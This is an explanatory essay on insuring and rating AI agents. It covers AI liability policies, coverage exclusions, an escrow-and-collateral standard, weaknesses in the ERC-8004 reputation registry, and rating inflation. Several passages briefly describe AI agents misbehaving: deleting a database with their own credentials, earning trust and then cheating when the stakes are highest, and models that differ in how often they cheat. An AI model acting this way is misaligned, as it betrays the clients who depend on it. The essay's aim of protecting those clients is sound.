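AI agents are also harder to insure because many of them run on the same few models. An insurer covering 10,000 independent jobs could expect about 50 losses, and would rarely see more than 65. But a fault in one popular model could raise the loss rate for thousands of deployers in the same week. The insurer would need large reserves to cover those losses, and would have to charge for holding them.

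### What insurers sell

Armilla, a Canadian company, sells specialist AI liability policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. *Armilla AI* (Lloyd's) describes it as the first such company to deal only in AI liability. It launched its policy in April 2025. Armilla (2026) announced in January that it had raised the limit to $25 million per organization. The policy covers other people's financial losses from a model's errors, as well as wrong decisions and misuse of tools by agents. Each policy includes an independent certification of the customer's AI system.

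The startup AIUC also combines insurance with inspection. According to Fortune (2025), it publishes a standard for agents, has auditors try to make them fail or leak data, and sells insurance priced according to how safe the system is. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. All three approaches give the insurer some information about how careful the customer is, which Shavell's analysis requires.

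Ordinary business insurance is becoming less likely to cover losses caused by AI. Older policies often covered AI by default because they didn't mention it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that insurers are now narrowing this cover separately in each type of policy, so a company with several policies may have none that covers a particular loss. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

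Errors-and-omissions insurance matters more to the client in the $400 job because it might have paid for the lost sales. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to physical property, so it probably wouldn't have covered them anyway.

Many policies still say nothing about AI, which could leave claims in dispute, according to a think-tank report described in Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new AI exclusions in other policies. If a person at the deployer approved the agent's merges after only a glance, the insurer could attribute the loss to the AI while the deployer attributes it to the person. Cyber policies raise a similar problem. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that insurers spent years defining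 what counts as a hack, and an agent that ruins a database using its own valid password doesn't fit that definition well.

Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She also says standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If she is right about that, an insurer that asks only about passwords and firewalls learns little about whether an agent will merge the wrong customers' records.

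A client should read the deployer's contract as well as its insurance certificate. Liability insurance pays what the deployer owes, so if the deployer's terms cap its liability at $400, a $25 million policy will pay the client at most $400. A deployer that guarantees 99% accuracy may also have no cover for breaking that guarantee, so Armilla advises companies to ask whether their existing policy excludes promises made in contracts.

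No insurer appears to have published how many AI claims it has paid or how much it paid on them. Until one does, figures like one loss in 200 jobs are guesses, and insurers also base their prices partly on guesses.

### Cover for agents that handle the client's money

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for agents' jobs that combines escrow, collateral and insurance. Two of the researchers work for t54.ai, the company that publishes the standard's code.

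Under the proposal, the agent's fee always goes into escrow. If the job also requires the agent to handle the client's money, such as for a trade, the client can buy protection for that money:

1. An underwriter, which acts as the insurer, estimates the risk and sets a premium and an amount of collateral.
2. The client pays the premium, and the deployer locks up the collateral.
3. The agent receives the money and does the job.
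4. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the deployer loses collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of the loss, up to the policy's limit.

If the deployer refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a human on the client's side accepts the whole risk.

Let M be the client's money, D the collateral, p the estimated chance of failure and λ the underwriter's markup. The premium is

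p(M − D)(1 + λ).

With $1,000 at risk, $500 of collateral and a 15% chance of failure, the fair premium is $75. A 100% markup raises it to $150.

The researchers simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which they did not try to match to real failure rates. At the fair premium, clients insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. A 10% markup left the underwriter with a surplus of 3,419. When the premium doubled, clients insured 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

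A fair premium breaks even on average, so an underwriter without reserves would end up in debt in about half of such simulations. The debt therefore doesn't show that the premium was too low. The 61% should also be read with care, because it leaves out the premiums that clients paid. Much of the loss was spread among clients rather than avoided, but deployers that refused to post collateral often lost the job, which prevented roughly 15% to 20% of failures.

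When the underwriter's estimates missed all of the risk, it charged very low premiums, clients insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt. Low premiums and high uptake can therefore be a sign that the insurer is about to fail.

The standard would do little for the client in the $400 job. That client handed over data rather than money, so the job would probably be covered only by the escrow. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that agents can also damage data and code, but leave pricing such losses to later work.

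### ERC-8004 and its ratings

A reputation system pays the client nothing. It helps the client avoid bad deployers, and it gives deployers future business to lose.

The main public system for agents is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed for the Ethereum blockchain. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services. Its reputation registry stores clients' ratings, and its validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live in January 2026, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working validation registry on the three main blockchains by mid-May.

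By then the identity registries listed about 173,000 agents, but most were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid file that listed a service.

The ratings are worse, since almost 99% or more on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a job. The system stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. One perfect score was enough to lift the typical agent above 90 out of 100. Submitting it cost less than six cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, where a thousand fake ratings would cost $2.70. The registry also accepts scores far outside the 100-point scale, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero.

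The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated because the same wallet had first funded them. This may overcount, since unconnected people who withdraw from the same exchange can also share a funder. But on two of the three blockchains, removing the flagged reviews left more than three-quarters of rated agents with no ratings.

According to Ethereum's text of the standard, fake identities can inflate ratings, and the standard leaves the filtering to other services. Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems, because an operator can pay itself, as many x402 users apparently do. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that even a genuine score doesn't show a buyer how much money to risk. An agent programmed to trust anyone rated above 90 might hand over $40,000 as readily as $4, so it needs a separate spending limit.

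### What human marketplaces suggest

Ratings between people are inflated even when the buyers are real. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found in 2002 that about 99% of the ratings eBay buyers left were positive. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden later found that the share of perfect scores on one large freelance marketplace rose from about a third to about 85% over several years. Clients' private ratings did not rise as much, so better work doesn't explain the increase. Clients apparently didn't want to harm a freelancer's prospects. Software that rates other software might not inflate scores for that reason, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarize reputations.

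Ratings still affect behavior. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that an eBay seller's sales went from growing about 5% a week to shrinking about 8% after the first negative rating. Sellers with poor reputations were also more likely to leave, though Cabral and Hortaçsu could not tell from the data how many came back under new names.

If new names are free, buyers have to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones. In an experiment on eBay, Resnick and colleagues found that buyers paid an established seller about 8% more than the same seller under new names. That difference is about $32 on a $400 job, so a deployer that stole one $400 payment and started again under a new name would profit unless it needed more than 12 jobs to earn the same trust.

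### A new model or a new name

A rating describes past work, and the deployer may have changed the model since then. Suppose an agent has 500 ratings averaging 4.9 stars, and its deployer switches overnight to a cheaper model whose work deserves 4.0. After 50 more jobs, the average is still 4.8. If clients don't notice the wrong merges, the average won't fall at all. The switch could matter a great deal because cheating rates vary widely between models.

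A marketplace could show ratings separately for each model, but a deployer might lie about which one it uses. Showing the last 20 ratings beside the full average would reveal a drop in ratings sooner. Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner can also sell its identity along with its ratings, so a previous deployer may have earned them.

Reputation depends on a lasting identity. Reid and colleagues note that an agent without one can cheat and return as a stranger. Like Chan, Hadfield and colleagues, they recommend identity binding, so that a thousand agents praising one another would count as one voice if the same person or company were behind them all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

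No widely trusted organization issues such identities. Reid and colleagues compare the gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. But a certificate for an agent would have to establish who is responsible for the agent, which is harder to automate than checking who controls a web address.

A verified identity wouldn't prevent last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds up trust and then cheats when the most money is at stake. A deployer whose reputation is worth $10,000 in future profit has no reason to steal $400. But if it can take payment for 100 such jobs at once, it can gain $40,000 by stealing from every client. Escrow removes most of that temptation, as does limiting how many prepaid jobs a deployer can have open.

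### Which losses each one covers

| | Small, frequent losses | Rare, large losses | Deliberate fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Pays up to its amount | Pays a small fraction | Deters it if the bond exceeds the gain |
| Insurance | Costs too much to administer | Pays up to the policy limit | Often excludes it |
| Reputation | Steers clients away from poor work they can notice | Pays nothing and gives little warning | Deters only deployers that value their name |

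Reputation works best for faults that many clients see, such as late delivery or missing files. Ratings are much less informative about rare, large losses. An agent that causes a $30,000 loss once in 200 jobs on average has about a 61% chance of completing 100 jobs without one, so its record may look the same as that of an agent that causes such losses a tenth as often.

Of bonds, insurance and reputation, only insurance could realistically pay the client's $30,000. It works poorly for small claims, because an adjuster's time could cost more than a $400 refund. It also often doesn't cover fraud, because liability policies generally exclude harm the insured intended.

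A bond is the most useful protection against an anonymous deployer who cheats, because the client can collect it without learning the deployer's name. For the $400 job, a marketplace could hold a $400 bond from each deployer and buy one insurance policy covering all of them, on condition that someone checks 100 records before each delivery. At the loss rate assumed here, the check and the fair premium would together add $47.50 to the price, compared with $150 for the premium alone if there were no check.
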